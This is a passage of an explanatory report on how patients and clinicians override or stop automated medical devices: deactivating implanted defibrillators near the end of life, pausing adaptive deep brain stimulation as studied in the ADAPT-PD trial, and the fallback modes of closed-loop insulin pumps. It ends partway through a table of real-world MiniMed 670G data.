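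| LivaNova (formerly ELA/Sorin) | Suspended | None |
| Medtronic | Suspended | A steady tone; a beeping or wavering tone signals a problem |

Devices from three of the five manufacturers make no sound to confirm that the magnet is working. If the magnet slips, the family may find out only when the next shock comes. These are only the usual responses, because a clinic's programming can change how a particular device responds.

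A Biotronik defibrillator turns shock therapy back on after eight hours, even if the magnet hasn't moved. Resuscitation Council UK's *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter-defibrillators towards the end of life* advises staff to lift the magnet for a few seconds every seven hours and put it back, and to do the same if they don't know who made the device. The limit could save a patient whose magnet was left on by mistake after an operation, but it can also turn shocks back on overnight, while everyone is asleep, for a dying patient who wants none.

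ICDs that sit entirely under the skin are another exception. Surgeons usually place them on the left side of the chest below the armpit, so the magnet goes in a different position, and CorHealth Ontario tells staff to phone for instructions. These devices do not pace a slow heart, so there is no pacing to continue while the magnet is in place.

A magnet is meant as a stopgap, and staff should arrange for someone to reprogram the device while it is in place. The magnet can become uncomfortable and damage the skin, so staff should check the skin if it stays on for more than 24 hours.

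### Deactivating the device

Deactivation is painless and requires no surgery, but it cannot be done by telephone. A trained person switches off the chosen functions with a programmer, a portable computer that communicates with the implant. Most manufacturers have their own programmers, so a hospital's programmer may not work with a particular patient's device.

A patient can give up some of the device's functions and keep others. The clinician can turn off the shocks and keep the rapid pacing, or turn off both and keep the ordinary pacing that relieves symptoms. A patient can also leave the settings alone and decline a new device when the battery runs down. If the patient changes their mind, a clinician can switch the shocks back on.

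Lampert, Hayes and colleagues, in *HRS Expert Consensus Statement on the Management of Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices*, set out the American procedure in 2010. A doctor must order the deactivation in writing. In an emergency a spoken order is enough, provided that the doctor writes it down within 24 hours. The medical record should confirm:

- that the patient or a legal surrogate asked for deactivation
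- that the patient has the capacity to decide, or who the proper surrogate is
- that someone discussed the consequences and any relevant alternatives
- exactly which therapies to switch off
- that staff told the family, where appropriate

The patient does not need to sign anything. Earlier guidelines asked for written consent, but Lampert and colleagues dropped that request because doctors do not require written consent before withdrawing other life-sustaining treatments.

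Discussing alternatives matters because a patient who asks for deactivation after a run of shocks may mainly want the shocks to stop. Different settings, medicines or ablation may achieve that and leave the patient protected. Patients also need to understand that switching off an ICD rarely causes death by itself, but that the device will no longer treat a fatal rhythm if one occurs. If it is already delivering shocks for such a rhythm, the patient may die soon after the shocks stop.

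### The right to stop treatment

The American and European heart rhythm societies published consensus statements in 2010. Lampert and colleagues hold that a patient with decision-making capacity may refuse any treatment or have it withdrawn, even if the patient is not terminally ill and will die without it. They see no ethical or legal difference between declining an ICD and having one switched off later. Under American law, a clinician who continues a treatment that the patient has refused commits battery, even if the clinician means well.

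In the European *EHRA Expert Consensus Statement on the management of cardiovascular implantable electronic devices*, Arnar, Boncinelli and colleagues discuss ICDs in people with irreversible or terminal illness. They too leave the decision to the patient or, in special conditions, a legal representative. They stress that they do not promote deactivation and that patients have every right to refuse it. This warning is useful because a hospital could otherwise come to treat deactivation as routine for the dying.

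Lampert and colleagues distinguish deactivation from assisted suicide and euthanasia by the clinician's intention and the cause of death. In deactivation, the clinician intends to remove a treatment that the patient finds burdensome, and the patient then dies of the underlying disease. In assisted suicide or euthanasia, the patient dies from a drug or other means that somebody supplied to cause death. The US Supreme Court made the same distinction in the Vacco case. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that a patient who refuses life-sustaining treatment "dies from an underlying fatal disease or pathology".

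American courts reached these principles in cases about other treatments. Karen Quinlan's case (1976) concerned a ventilator, and the Cruzan case (1990) concerned a feeding tube. As of 2010, the Supreme Court had not ruled on an ICD or a pacemaker. Lampert and colleagues consider the law clear anyway, because the right belongs to the patient and does not depend on the type of treatment.

Later guidance takes the same position. Resuscitation Council UK says that professionals must comply when an informed patient with capacity asks to stop treatment, even if they think the request is unwise. A newer guideline from the British Heart Rhythm Society, *The discontinuation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator shock therapies*, says that people should have the chance to discuss switching off shocks before their last days. A Dutch study published in March 2026 still judged clinical practice against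 the 2010 European statement.

### Objections, and the harder case of pacemakers

Few doctors object to switching off a defibrillator's shocks for a dying patient who wants them off. More object to turning off a pacemaker in someone whose heart will not beat adequately without it, because that patient may die at once. In a survey cited by Lampert and colleagues, about 10% of clinicians who cared for people with cardiac implants regarded turning off a pacemaker in such a patient as a form of assisted suicide or euthanasia.

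One objection is that an ICD acts only now and then, while a pacemaker may be sustaining life at every moment. Lampert and colleagues answer that a ventilator also works continuously, and doctors may withdraw it. Another objection is that the patient has depended on the pacemaker for years. They reply that patients may also stop long-term dialysis. They think it makes no moral difference whether a treatment works inside or outside the body.

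Some critics distinguish treatments that restore the body's own balance, such as a defibrillator's shock, from treatments that take over a function the body has lost. A pacemaker often belongs to the second group, but so do ventilators and artificial feeding.

These replies are strong against anyone who accepts the withdrawal of a ventilator, but less persuasive to someone who doubts the distinction between foreseeing a death and intending it. A clinician who turns off a pacemaker may know that the patient will die within minutes, and must rely on that distinction. The comparison with ventilators shows that doctors and courts already accept it, but does not prove them right.

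In *Turn the Beat Around*, Noah (2013) asks whether switching off an implanted heart pump is more like withdrawing a ventilator or removing a transplanted heart. A patient who regrets a heart transplant presumably has no right to have a surgeon remove the new heart. Noah says similar questions arise with pacemakers and ICDs.

Lampert and colleagues answer that a transplanted organ becomes part of the patient. It responds to changes in the body and needs no external energy source or expert to control it, whereas a pacemaker lacks these features. Responsiveness is becoming less useful as a test, because closed-loop devices also respond to such changes. The other two features still distinguish organs from implants, since even an adaptive device needs a battery and someone to program it.

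They also point out that deactivating an ICD leaves no wound, while cutting one out would injure the patient, as would removing a transplanted pig valve. A patient therefore cannot insist on surgical removal when reprogramming would have the same effect.

The remaining objection is that stopping pacing may not benefit the patient. Pacing, unlike an ICD's shocks, does not hurt, and some clinicians believe that it does not prolong dying and that stopping it could worsen heart failure symptoms. Lampert and colleagues reply that the patient may find a prolonged illness itself a burden, and that palliative care can relieve new symptoms. Pitcher and colleagues are more cautious and consider pacemaker deactivation very rarely appropriate in end-of-life care unless the patient specifically asks for it. The law also varies, and in 2010 some European countries prohibited doctors from turning off pacing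 in patients who depended on it.

### Surrogates, advance directives and clinicians who decline

A patient near death may no longer be able to decide. In the United States, the legal surrogate then has the same right to stop treatment as the patient. The surrogate should follow the patient's wishes and values or, if these are unknown, decide in the patient's best interests. Lampert and colleagues suggest asking the family what the patient would tell them to do if the patient could wake for 15 minutes and understand the situation. In the United Kingdom, the decision must be in the patient's best interests, and staff should consider the views of those close to the patient.

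People can set out their wishes in an advance directive, but few directives mention the ICD. Freemantle and Murtagh, in *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator devices*, describe an American study of patients' records. In that study, 57% of patients had an advance directive, but only one patient's directive covered deactivation. That patient wrote it four months after receiving the implant and died ten years later, two days after a clinician switched the shocks off.

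A do-not-resuscitate order does not determine whether an ICD's shocks should be switched off either. A patient may refuse chest compressions and still want the ICD to act, or may want the shocks off because the device is misfiring but still accept resuscitation. Resuscitation Council UK considers it unethical to assume that one decision implies the other. Staff therefore have to ask about both, and they often don't. In research cited by CorHealth Ontario, of 65 patients with a do-not-resuscitate order, 65% still had their shocks switched on 24 hours before death, and 51% did an hour before. Some may have wanted this, but it is unlikely that half did.

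Clinicians and the manufacturers' representatives who assist them may refuse to deactivate a device if doing so conflicts with their beliefs. Under the American statement, a clinician who refuses must not abandon the patient or press personal views on them, and must involve a willing colleague. If none can be found, the hospital's management or ethics committee should help. The British rule that professionals must comply also leaves room for an individual to refuse, since another professional can carry out the request. This protects both the patient and the clinician in a large hospital, but in a remote place with one qualified person, a refusal on grounds of conscience may keep the device on for days.

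### How often deactivation comes in time

The best long-term figures come from Leiden in the Netherlands. In *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life*, al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 1,606 ICD patients who died between 2006 and 2022. Clinicians had switched off the shocks before death in 42% of these patients. The share rose from 7% for deaths in 2006 to 59% for deaths in 2022, but nearly all the increase came before 2015.

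| When clinicians switched off the shocks | Patients | Share of the 671 deactivations |
|---|---|---|
| More than a month before death | 176 | 26% |
| During the last month, before the final day | 274 | 41% |
| On the last day of life | 221 | 33% |

Only 450 of the 1,606 patients (28%) therefore had their shocks turned off before the day they died. Nobody could have planned for some of the other deaths, and an ICD should stay on in a patient who is otherwise well, but leaving out the 162 sudden deaths raises the overall deactivation rate only from 42% to 45%.

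Clinicians had switched off the shocks in 59% of patients who died of cancer and 45% of those who died of heart failure. Heart failure tends to worsen and improve repeatedly, so the final decline is harder to recognise. al Jaff and colleagues suggest raising the subject when a patient is admitted to hospital with heart failure, since about one in six such patients die within 30 days. Clinicians could also have raised it when the battery ran down, since 11% of the patients had received a replacement device in their last year of life.

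The study covers one Dutch hospital and does not show how many patients were shocked as they died. Lampert and colleagues put the share at 20% in the last weeks of life. CorHealth Ontario, citing a 2014 study by Westerdahl and colleagues, puts it at about 30% in the last 24 hours. The higher figure may not apply to most patients today. al Jaff and colleagues describe Swedish research on devices removed after death. In that research, 35% of patients had ventricular tachycardia in their final hour, but 82% of them had received the ICD after surviving a dangerous heart rhythm. In Leiden, only about a third had received it for that reason, and most of the rest had it as a precaution.

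Many patients die without having discussed whether to deactivate the device. In a survey of 30 patients described by Freemantle and Murtagh, four had talked about deactivation with a doctor or nurse, though 83% said they would raise end-of-life questions after multiple shocks. Other patients wait for the clinician to raise the subject, and some assume it is unimportant if the clinician doesn't. In a Swedish survey, 58% of nurses were reluctant to discuss deactivation because they were unsure how to approach the conversation or answer questions.

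Patients disagree about when to discuss stopping the device. In one British study, 52% wanted the discussion before implantation and 22% only once they were terminally ill. In a Swedish survey of 2,403 patients, 40% never wanted to discuss the end of life.

CorHealth Ontario recommends set prompts for discussing deactivation, including repeated shocks, a new serious illness, a do-not-resuscitate order and admission to a hospice, with a review at least once a year. These are sensible, but researchers have hardly tested which prompts work. Of the 22 studies that Freemantle and Murtagh reviewed, only one, a 2019 trial with 525 participants, was randomised. The rest were mostly interviews, surveys and reviews of records, which can show why conversations don't happen but not which remedy would lead to earlier deactivation.

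### When nobody nearby has the means

Suppose a man with advanced cancer is dying at home, and his ICD begins to shock him in the evening. He is awake and asks for it to stop. His right to refuse is clear, but a doctor has to confirm his decision and write an order, and somebody has to find out who made the device and bring the matching programmer. The family cannot do any of this alone, and the ICD will keep treating fast rhythms while they try to reach someone.

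If the rhythm persists and nobody has a magnet, the device may keep delivering shocks for up to 15 minutes before it finishes its sequence, according to CorHealth Ontario. If the arrhythmia comes and goes, shocks can recur for hours. They can continue after the patient has died. Lampert and colleagues quote a relative of a patient whose defibrillator "went off 12 times in one night". The hospital said it had adjusted the device and sent him home, where the shocks started again. In Britain, a hospital trust settled out of court after staff failed in 2012 to deactivate a dying man's ICD, which distressed his family.

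The missing help is mostly technical, and manufacturers' representatives often provide it. A survey of American specialists and representatives found that the representatives performed about half of all deactivations. Lampert and colleagues want medical staff to perform them, with the representative supplying the programmer and advice. The representative would perform the deactivation only in the rare case when no clinician can arrive in time. Even then, company policy may forbid the representative to help, and the doctor has to find someone else.

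Magnets are much easier to supply. CorHealth Ontario recommends them for emergency departments, ambulances, hospices, nursing homes and visiting palliative care staff. Lampert and colleagues suggest that clinicians also consider giving one, with instructions, to patients who have a terminal diagnosis. A patient's own magnet is the closest thing to a stop button for an ICD, but it must be in place before the next shock, and someone else may have to hold it there.

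A frightened relative could use a magnet kept at home to block a shock that the patient would have wanted. Lampert and colleagues therefore say that using the magnet is justified only if the patient has decided to forgo further treatment from the device. The clinician should record that decision when handing over the magnet, show the family where to tape it, and tell them whether the device makes a sound in response and whether the magnet's effect has a time limit. The family also needs a phone number that is answered at night, so that someone with a programmer can come and turn off the shocks so they stay off without the magnet.

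## Pausing adaptive deep brain stimulation

When a patient pauses the adaptive mode of Medtronic's brain stimulator, stimulation returns to a fixed level set by the clinician. Unlike an ICD patient who has the shocks switched off, this patient still receives the treatment, but without automatic adjustment.

### Pausing is different from turning off

To pause adaptive therapy, the patient needs a handset and a small communicator that links it to the implant. Medtronic's *Percept™ PC Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) patient handbook* tells patients to switch on both devices, open the therapy app and connect before they can change anything. They can then press one button to pause and another to resume. The implant works even when the handset and communicator are off, so a patient who rarely uses them may find the batteries flat when they need a pause.

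Turning the therapy off is a separate command, which the patient has to confirm. Medtronic warns patients not to use it without first talking to their clinician, because their symptoms might return, which can cause a medical emergency for some people. The handbook has no such warning about the pause.

Pausing adaptive mode can either raise or lower stimulation. Suppose the clinician has set limits of 2.0 and 3.0 milliamps for adaptive mode and a fixed level of 2.5 for when it is paused. A patient who pauses while the device is delivering 3.0 gets less current, but one who pauses at 2.0 gets more. If too much stimulation is causing involuntary movements (dyskinesia), pausing at 2.0 could make them worse. Patients can also raise or lower the stimulation themselves or choose among preset programs, but only if the clinician has enabled these options.

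### Why a fixed level can be safer than none

People who have had brain stimulation for years can develop a potentially life-threatening withdrawal syndrome within hours to days of it stopping, according to *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes*, a guideline from the German Society of Neurology. The patient becomes much less able to move and develops a fever, and the nerves that regulate automatic functions such as blood pressure begin to fail. Adjusting medicines is not enough, and doctors need to restore stimulation as soon as possible.

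The syndrome is uncommon. *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease Patients* reviewed 210 people with brain stimulators and found 28 whose battery had shut down. Most had only a temporary worsening of movement, but three needed intensive care. The cases collected in *Parkinsonism-Hyperpyrexia Syndrome* include two men who fell ill after stimulation stopped and recovered once it resumed. A third man died after his battery ran out and surgeons replaced the device late. With so few cases, nobody can say reliably which patients are at risk, which is a good reason not to make turning the stimulator off the easiest choice.

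The fixed level is also a treatment the patient has usually tried, as everyone had in the trial that supported approval. But Parkinson's disease progresses, and a level that suited a patient three years ago may now be too weak. Clinicians should therefore check the fixed level whenever they revise the adaptive settings, even if the patient never uses it.

The FDA lists the pause first among the measures that limit the risks of the adaptive mode. A patient who could not operate the control would have the automation without that protection. The rule is not to implant a stimulator, fixed or adaptive, in someone who can't operate the control and has no help. With the adaptive mode, the helper also has to be nearby to pause it when problems occur, so a relative who visits once a week would not be enough.

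### The ADAPT-PD trial

The main evidence on the adaptive mode comes from ADAPT-PD, a trial that Medtronic ran at ten centres in the United States, Canada and Europe. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) reports on the trial's main group of 68 patients. The FDA's summary adds 17 whose electrodes steered the current in a particular direction. All 85 had Parkinson's disease and were already doing well on fixed stimulation and stable medication.

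Patients first spent about a month on their usual fixed stimulation. After a setup period of up to two months, those who found both adaptive modes (single-threshold and dual-threshold) acceptable used each for 30 days, in random order and without knowing which they were receiving. Those who found only one acceptable used that one. Patients could then continue in their preferred mode for about ten months.

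Sixty of the 85 patients reached the 30-day evaluations, 43 with both modes and 17 with one. By the end of the trial, 34 had withdrawn. Twelve of these had no usable brain signal or could not be set up, six did better on fixed stimulation, and seven had trouble with travel, costs or the study's demands. The others left for various reasons, including one death unrelated to the device.

The main measure was "good time", the number of hours a day when symptoms were controlled without troublesome dyskinesia. Patients recorded it in a diary every half hour for at least three days. The table shows results for the main group.

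| | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients evaluated | 35 | 40 |
| Good time on fixed stimulation | 12.2 hours a day | 12.3 hours a day |
| Good time on adaptive stimulation | 12.9 hours a day | 13.6 hours a day |
| Change in time with poorly controlled symptoms | −0.7 hours a day | −1.6 hours a day |
| Met the trial's success threshold | 79% | 91% |
| Preferred adaptive stimulation | 22 of 33 | 28 of 40 |
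| Preferred fixed stimulation | 7 of 33 | 4 of 40 |

The success rates sound better than they are. A patient counted as a success if they lost less than two hours of good time a day with adaptive stimulation, so even a loss of an hour and a half qualified. The FDA found a statistical flaw in the original threshold, and its replacement was set after the data were in, which ruled out a formal test. The rates also leave out patients who tried a mode and found it unacceptable. When the FDA included them, success fell to 64% for the single-threshold mode and 79% for the dual-threshold mode.

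The average gain of 1.3 hours in dual-threshold mode is more encouraging, since the FDA regards one hour as clinically significant. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease*, point out that results varied widely: good time increased for 22 patients in that mode and decreased for 13, while in single-threshold mode it increased for 13 and decreased for 16. They note that clinicians can often achieve a gain of about this size by reprogramming fixed stimulation. Before the comparison, the trial allowed up to two months for adjusting the adaptive modes but none for the fixed settings, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attention.

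According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, patients were almost as likely to choose an adaptive mode that had given them less good time, as recorded in their diaries, as one that had given them more. They may have valued something the diaries didn't record, such as steadier symptoms or fewer side effects at certain times of day. They also knew when they were on adaptive stimulation, so hope for a new treatment could have influenced their choice.

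### Side effects and pauses during the trial

Side effects were most common while clinicians were looking for the right settings. During the initial month of fixed stimulation, 4 of 85 patients had a side effect related to stimulation, and the later figures were higher.

| Phase | Patients with a stimulation-related side effect | Clinic visits for side effects that involved a pause |
|---|---|---|
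| Setup and adjustment | 39 of 70 | 48 visits by 25 patients |
| 30-day evaluations | 17 of 60 | 10 visits by 7 patients |
| Long-term follow-up | 17 of 59 | 10 visits by 9 patients |

The most frequent problems were worse Parkinson's symptoms, dyskinesia and tremor. The trial counted any complaint that required reprogramming as an adverse event, so many of these events were part of finding suitable settings. HMP Global Learning Network's *Personalized, Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Effective in Patients With PD* reports 60 such events during setup in the main group of 68, and all resolved with reprogramming except one case of insomnia. Bronte-Stewart and colleagues found no serious device-related events through the ten-month follow-up. In a later optional phase, one patient had a fall and a spinal fracture, which the FDA's summary classifies as serious device events.

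The month of fixed stimulation is a poor comparison for these figures because patients had long since adjusted to their fixed settings and spent much longer in the adaptive phases. Even so, more than half of patients had a problem during setup, which is why the FDA wants patients to have quick access to unscheduled appointments in the first months.

The figures above cover only visits for side effects. The FDA does not report how often patients paused the adaptive mode at home, how quickly they felt better or how soon they resumed it. It does report that the mode ran for an average of 97.2% of the time in the single-threshold evaluations and 98.6% in the dual-threshold ones. Over 30 days, the mode would therefore not be running for about 20 hours and 10 hours, respectively. Pauses at home were therefore either short or rare for most patients, though a few may have used them heavily.

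### What the long-term phase cannot show

Of the 45 patients in the main group who began the evaluations, 44 chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. The choice was weighted toward staying, because anyone who returned to fixed stimulation had to leave the study. Patients who could not tolerate the adaptive modes had already dropped out. The result shows that people who got on well with adaptive stimulation were willing to continue, but it can't be used to predict how many new patients would.

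The trial randomised only the order of the two adaptive modes and did not assign anyone to stay on fixed stimulation for the same ten months. It therefore cannot show whether adaptive stimulation reduced falls, slowed the return of symptoms or improved quality of life compared with fixed stimulation. Quality-of-life scores stayed about the same for at least a year. In a progressive disease, this could mean that adaptive stimulation helped, or that patients would have been just as stable without it. Finding out would require a trial that randomly assigned patients to adaptive or fixed stimulation and kept both them and their assessors unaware of which they received.

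The FDA concluded that the data did not establish whether adaptive stimulation works better than fixed stimulation, but were enough to approve it as an option for carefully selected patients. It gave weight to patients' ability to pause the adaptive mode at any time and return to the fixed one.

### Current practice

Doctors now use adaptive stimulation in routine care (Florin and Kühn, 2026). Koeglsperger and colleagues advise waiting at least a month after surgery before starting it, because the operation can temporarily suppress the brain signal. They want clinicians to confirm that the signal is stable and to keep reviewing the thresholds, since medication and disease progression can change the signal. If a patient has no reliable signal, fixed stimulation should remain the default.

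Early experience outside the trial is limited. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) programmed eight patients' devices in dual-threshold mode and asked the patients about their symptoms at home during two weeks of each kind of stimulation. Overall well-being improved for the group and clearly improved in three individuals. Six patients chose to stay on the adaptive mode. All eight knew which mode they were in. In some cases the device adapted to electrical interference instead of the brain signal, and clinicians had to correct its settings. Koeglsperger and colleagues warn that heartbeats and ordinary movements can cause the same problem.

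### How much control patients should have

For *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (2020), Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers, nearly all of whom worked on adaptive stimulation. Thirteen raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control, but disagreed about whether patients had too little control or could have too much.

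The case for limiting patients' control is strongest when the electrodes reach the brain's reward circuits, as they do in some treatments for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A patient who could turn up the current might do so for pleasure. Too much stimulation of these circuits can cause mania and risk-taking, which would impair the judgement the patient needs to turn it down. One researcher therefore thought patients should be able to switch the device on and off but not adjust it. Others thought that people with essential tremor, whose electrodes are elsewhere, could have more control.

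Other researchers stressed that patients need to be able to override stimulation they do not want. One said concerns about control were much smaller because patients could leave the adaptive mode at any time. Some also wanted limits on clinicians. A doctor who turned down a stimulator remotely might prevent harm, but would also be changing a person's brain activity. One researcher suggested that even authorised staff should need the patient's permission each time.

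Patients may not want to take over the settings. Muñoz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Klein in which most people with conventional brain stimulation preferred their clinician to have the main control. Patients can still contribute a great deal without choosing the current. Koeglsperger and colleagues cite recent studies in which patients reliably guided the programming of their stimulators by rating how they felt on a simple scale.

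Medtronic's pause avoids much of this disagreement, because a patient who refuses the automation still cannot exceed a level the clinician considers safe. It would also be a reasonable starting point for reward-circuit stimulation, if the clinician chose the fixed level with misuse in mind. But the adaptive mode is approved only for Parkinson's disease, and rules for other conditions are unsettled. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* repeats a 2016 point by Kellmeyer and colleagues that nobody has yet developed criteria for when a person should be able to override a device and when a device should override a person.

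### Overriding a change that nobody notices

A patient has to suspect a problem before pausing the device. *Ethical challenges of adaptive deep brain stimulation* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, argues that debates about autonomy have become confused because people define the word differently. It instead sorts control by whether it comes from the patient (internal) or from outside (external), and by whether the patient perceives it. The article identifies three problems with external control, and the last column of the table applies them to Medtronic's pause.

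| Kind of external control | Ethical problem | Would a pause help? |
|---|---|---|
| From another person, such as a hacker, and unperceived | Manipulation of the patient | Only if someone discovers it, and not if the intruder has also changed the fixed level |
| From the device's own automation, and unperceived | The patient may mistake the device's influence for their own will, and responsibility becomes unclear | Yes, but the patient may see no reason to use it |
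| Perceived by the patient | Dependence or addiction, and a weaker capacity for self-control | Yes, but a dependent patient may not want to |

The framework is useful because it separates having an override from being able to use it. Its treatment of perceived control as mainly a source of dependence is less convincing, because a patient who notices the device acting can also judge whether it is helping, and the pause works best for such a patient.

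People with Parkinson's disease who notice stiffness or involuntary movements can pause adaptive mode without feeling the current change or knowing what the device did. The FDA therefore wants clinicians to teach patients and caregivers how to handle the effects of too much and too little stimulation. Changes in mood are harder to recognise. One researcher interviewed by Muñoz and colleagues imagined a device that misclassified a patient's happiness at a family wedding as the start of mania and reduced stimulation, which made the patient depressed. The patient might attribute the depression to the end of the weekend rather than to the device.

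Even a change of mode can go uncorrected for weeks. In ADAPT-PD, someone mistakenly reprogrammed one patient's device to fixed stimulation, and the patient stayed on it throughout the adaptive evaluation. The FDA does not report whether the patient noticed a difference.

One of the researchers suggested that the device could alert the patient before turning itself down, and let the patient refuse. This might work in dual-threshold mode, where stimulation in the trial typically took two and a half minutes to ramp up and five minutes to ramp down. In single-threshold mode, a ramp typically took a quarter of a second, too fast for anyone to respond. Alerts before every change would also bring back the constant requests that automation is meant to remove. A more practical alert would report an unusual pattern, such as several hours at the upper current limit, and suggest a pause or a call to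 the clinic.

Other people can notice changes that the patient misses. Muñoz and colleagues suggest that patients choose a caregiver who can help adjust the stimulation or find medical care, and that patients and clinicians agree early on when each should step in. The agreement could list signs of a mood change, such as sleeping much less or spending much more than usual, and specify whether the caregiver may pause the device if the patient objects.

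Clinics could also schedule pauses instead of waiting for a complaint. In Busch and colleagues' method, patients spend two weeks in each mode and answer repeated questions at home. This would let them compare adaptive and fixed stimulation even if they couldn't feel individual adjustments. Repeating the comparison about once a year, or after a major change in medication, could reveal a slow decline that neither the patient nor the family had connected with the device. It would not catch a brief error, and patients who knew which mode they were in might still favour the one they expected to work.

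## Fallback modes and alarms when the loop fails

Automation can stop without anyone choosing to stop it, as when a sensor falls off, a radio link drops, or a reading is so wrong that acting on it would be dangerous. The device then has to enter a fallback mode, a simpler state that does not depend on the faulty part. The safety of this mode depends on what the device delivers while in it, and on whether somebody notices the failure and knows what to do.

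### What the device should do

In its 2023 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to design devices that detect unsafe conditions and respond to them. Missing data is easy to detect, but a sensor can also drift or pick up noise from movement and still send plausible numbers. Some devices may therefore need to monitor the sensor's performance and switch to a backup sensor or a fallback mode when it deteriorates.

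In the FDA's example, a sensor disconnects from a device that is delivering a drug, and the device switches to a fixed, predetermined rate and notifies the user. It should also show why the mode changed, how to fix the problem, how much drug it delivered in automatic mode, and the patient's recent vital signs.

People need time to respond. A nurse at the bedside can act within seconds, while a parent woken by an alarm at night has to find the pump, read the message and perhaps prick a child's finger. The FDA wants manufacturers to allow for reaction time, training and access to the controls, and to verify that users can carry out the tasks the fallback mode requires. The device should not impede a user who takes over.

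Resuming automation is also risky. If someone injected 4 units of insulin during an outage, that insulin is still active, and a controller with no record of it could deliver more. The FDA therefore suggests that, before automation resumes, the device prompt the user to enter any treatment given by hand.

### Losing the glucose signal

The table, based on the July 2026 comparison by ADCES, shows what each of the five American insulin systems delivers after a glucose sensor stops transmitting and the signal does not come back. It assumes that the MiniMed 780G's user sleeps through the request for a fingerstick reading, and that the iLet's user answers every request.

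| System | After 20 minutes | After several hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Safe Basal, a rate set by the controller that no longer responds to glucose | Programmed basal rates | Programmed basal rates |
| Omnipod 5 | Automated Limited, also a rate set by the controller that does not respond to glucose | The same | The same |
| t:slim X2 and Mobi | Programmed basal rates | Programmed basal rates | Programmed basal rates |
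| twiist | Programmed basal rates, or about to change to them | Programmed basal rates | Programmed basal rates |
| iLet | Automatic doses based on fingerstick readings and the user's past needs | The same | No insulin |

Four of the systems keep supplying background insulin indefinitely, but at a rate that does not depend on glucose. Suppose the controller has suspended insulin because glucose is at 85 mg/dL and falling, and the sensor signal then disappears. If the pump returns to a programmed rate of 0.8 units an hour, it delivers 0.8 units over the next hour that the controller might have withheld. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, that insulin lowers it by 40 mg/dL over the following hours. The user has also lost the sensor's low-glucose alarm, so a fingerstick is the only way to find out whether glucose is low.

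When the signal returns, Omnipod 5, twiist and the Tandem pumps resume full automation without user action. Once the 780G has dropped to programmed rates, its user has to enter a fingerstick reading before full automation can resume.

Omnipod 5 also falls back when it has withheld insulin for a long time, not only when it loses sensor data. It sounds an alarm and delivers its fixed rate until the user clears the alarm. Otherwise, someone whose sensor reads falsely low could go without insulin for hours. After a long period at maximum delivery, the system stays in automated mode and prompts the user to check the sensor and look for the cause of the high glucose.

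### Which fallback suits which user

An advantage of programmed basal rates is that a clinician has usually reviewed them, though the review may be old. Tandem's and twiist's controllers start from these rates in everyday use, so a badly outdated rate may show up in the person's glucose. The 780G's automatic mode calculates its own rates instead. After two years of growth, a teenager on that pump might need 1.2 units an hour but get the programmed 0.8 when the pump falls back, a third less than needed, with no earlier sign that the setting was wrong.

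Omnipod 5 avoids this by using the controller's recent estimate, and it never moves the user to Manual Mode by itself. It suits heavy sleepers and children at school, because a reasonable basal rate continues even if nobody responds. But a user who ignores the notification could go days without an automatic response to high or low glucose.

For three days, the iLet's fallback is the most capable of the five because it continues to calculate every dose, including meal doses. After that it is the worst, because the iLet has no programmed rates to use and the insulin stops, putting the user at risk of ketoacidosis. The fallback suits someone who cannot work out doses but can reliably test their blood. It is much less suitable for someone who may run out of sensors on a long trip.

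ADCES calls a backup plan vital for iLet users and advises them to carry a glucose meter at all times. The pump displays the user's total daily, basal and meal insulin, which can help in calculating injection doses. But a person who chose the iLet to avoid calculating doses would be starting injections just when the loop had failed, so the clinic should write the plan in advance. The plan should also cover the return to the pump, because a long-acting injection works for about a day and the iLet starts delivering insulin again as soon as the sensor reconnects, so the two doses could overlap.

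### The MiniMed 670G

In September 2016, the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first hybrid closed-loop system on the market. Its Auto Mode adjusted basal insulin automatically, but the system often dropped out of that mode, and keeping it there took a lot of attention from users. They had to calibrate the sensor with a fingerstick at least every 12 hours, and Medtronic's *Getting Started with MiniMed™ 670G System with SmartGuard Auto Mode* describes four times a day as optimal.

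The pump went into Safe Basal if it lost the sensor signal, if a calibration expired, or if a fingerstick reading differed from the sensor's by 35% or more, such as a fingerstick of 120 mg/dL against a sensor reading of 200. According to Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode*, the pump left automation altogether if the user had not resolved the problem within 90 minutes. It also left automation after certain alarms, including those for high glucose and blocked insulin flow.

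An exit from Auto Mode could leave people with less protection than they had before they started using it. The pump had a separate feature that suspended insulin when glucose was low or about to be. Auto Mode turned this feature off, and after an exit the user had to turn it back on in a settings screen. If they fell asleep without doing so, the pump would keep delivering insulin while their glucose was low.

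Several groups followed people who started on the 670G in ordinary care. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) covers children and adults at Stanford. *Real world hybrid closed‐loop discontinuation* (2020) and *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world* (2020) each report on 92 young people, apparently the same people. The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) covers patients at Boston Children's Hospital, and *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* covers children.

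| Group | Time in Auto Mode | Stopped using it |
|---|---|---|
| 79 people aged 9 to 61, Stanford | Not given | At least 28% by 3 months, 33% at 12 months |
| 92 young people | 65.5% in month 1, 51.2% in month 6 | 30% within 6 months |
| 83 patients aged 6 to 25, Boston | 10% to 90% among those who continued | 19% within months |
| 71 children, Australia | 78% at 4 weeks, 63% at 6 months | 8% within 6 months |

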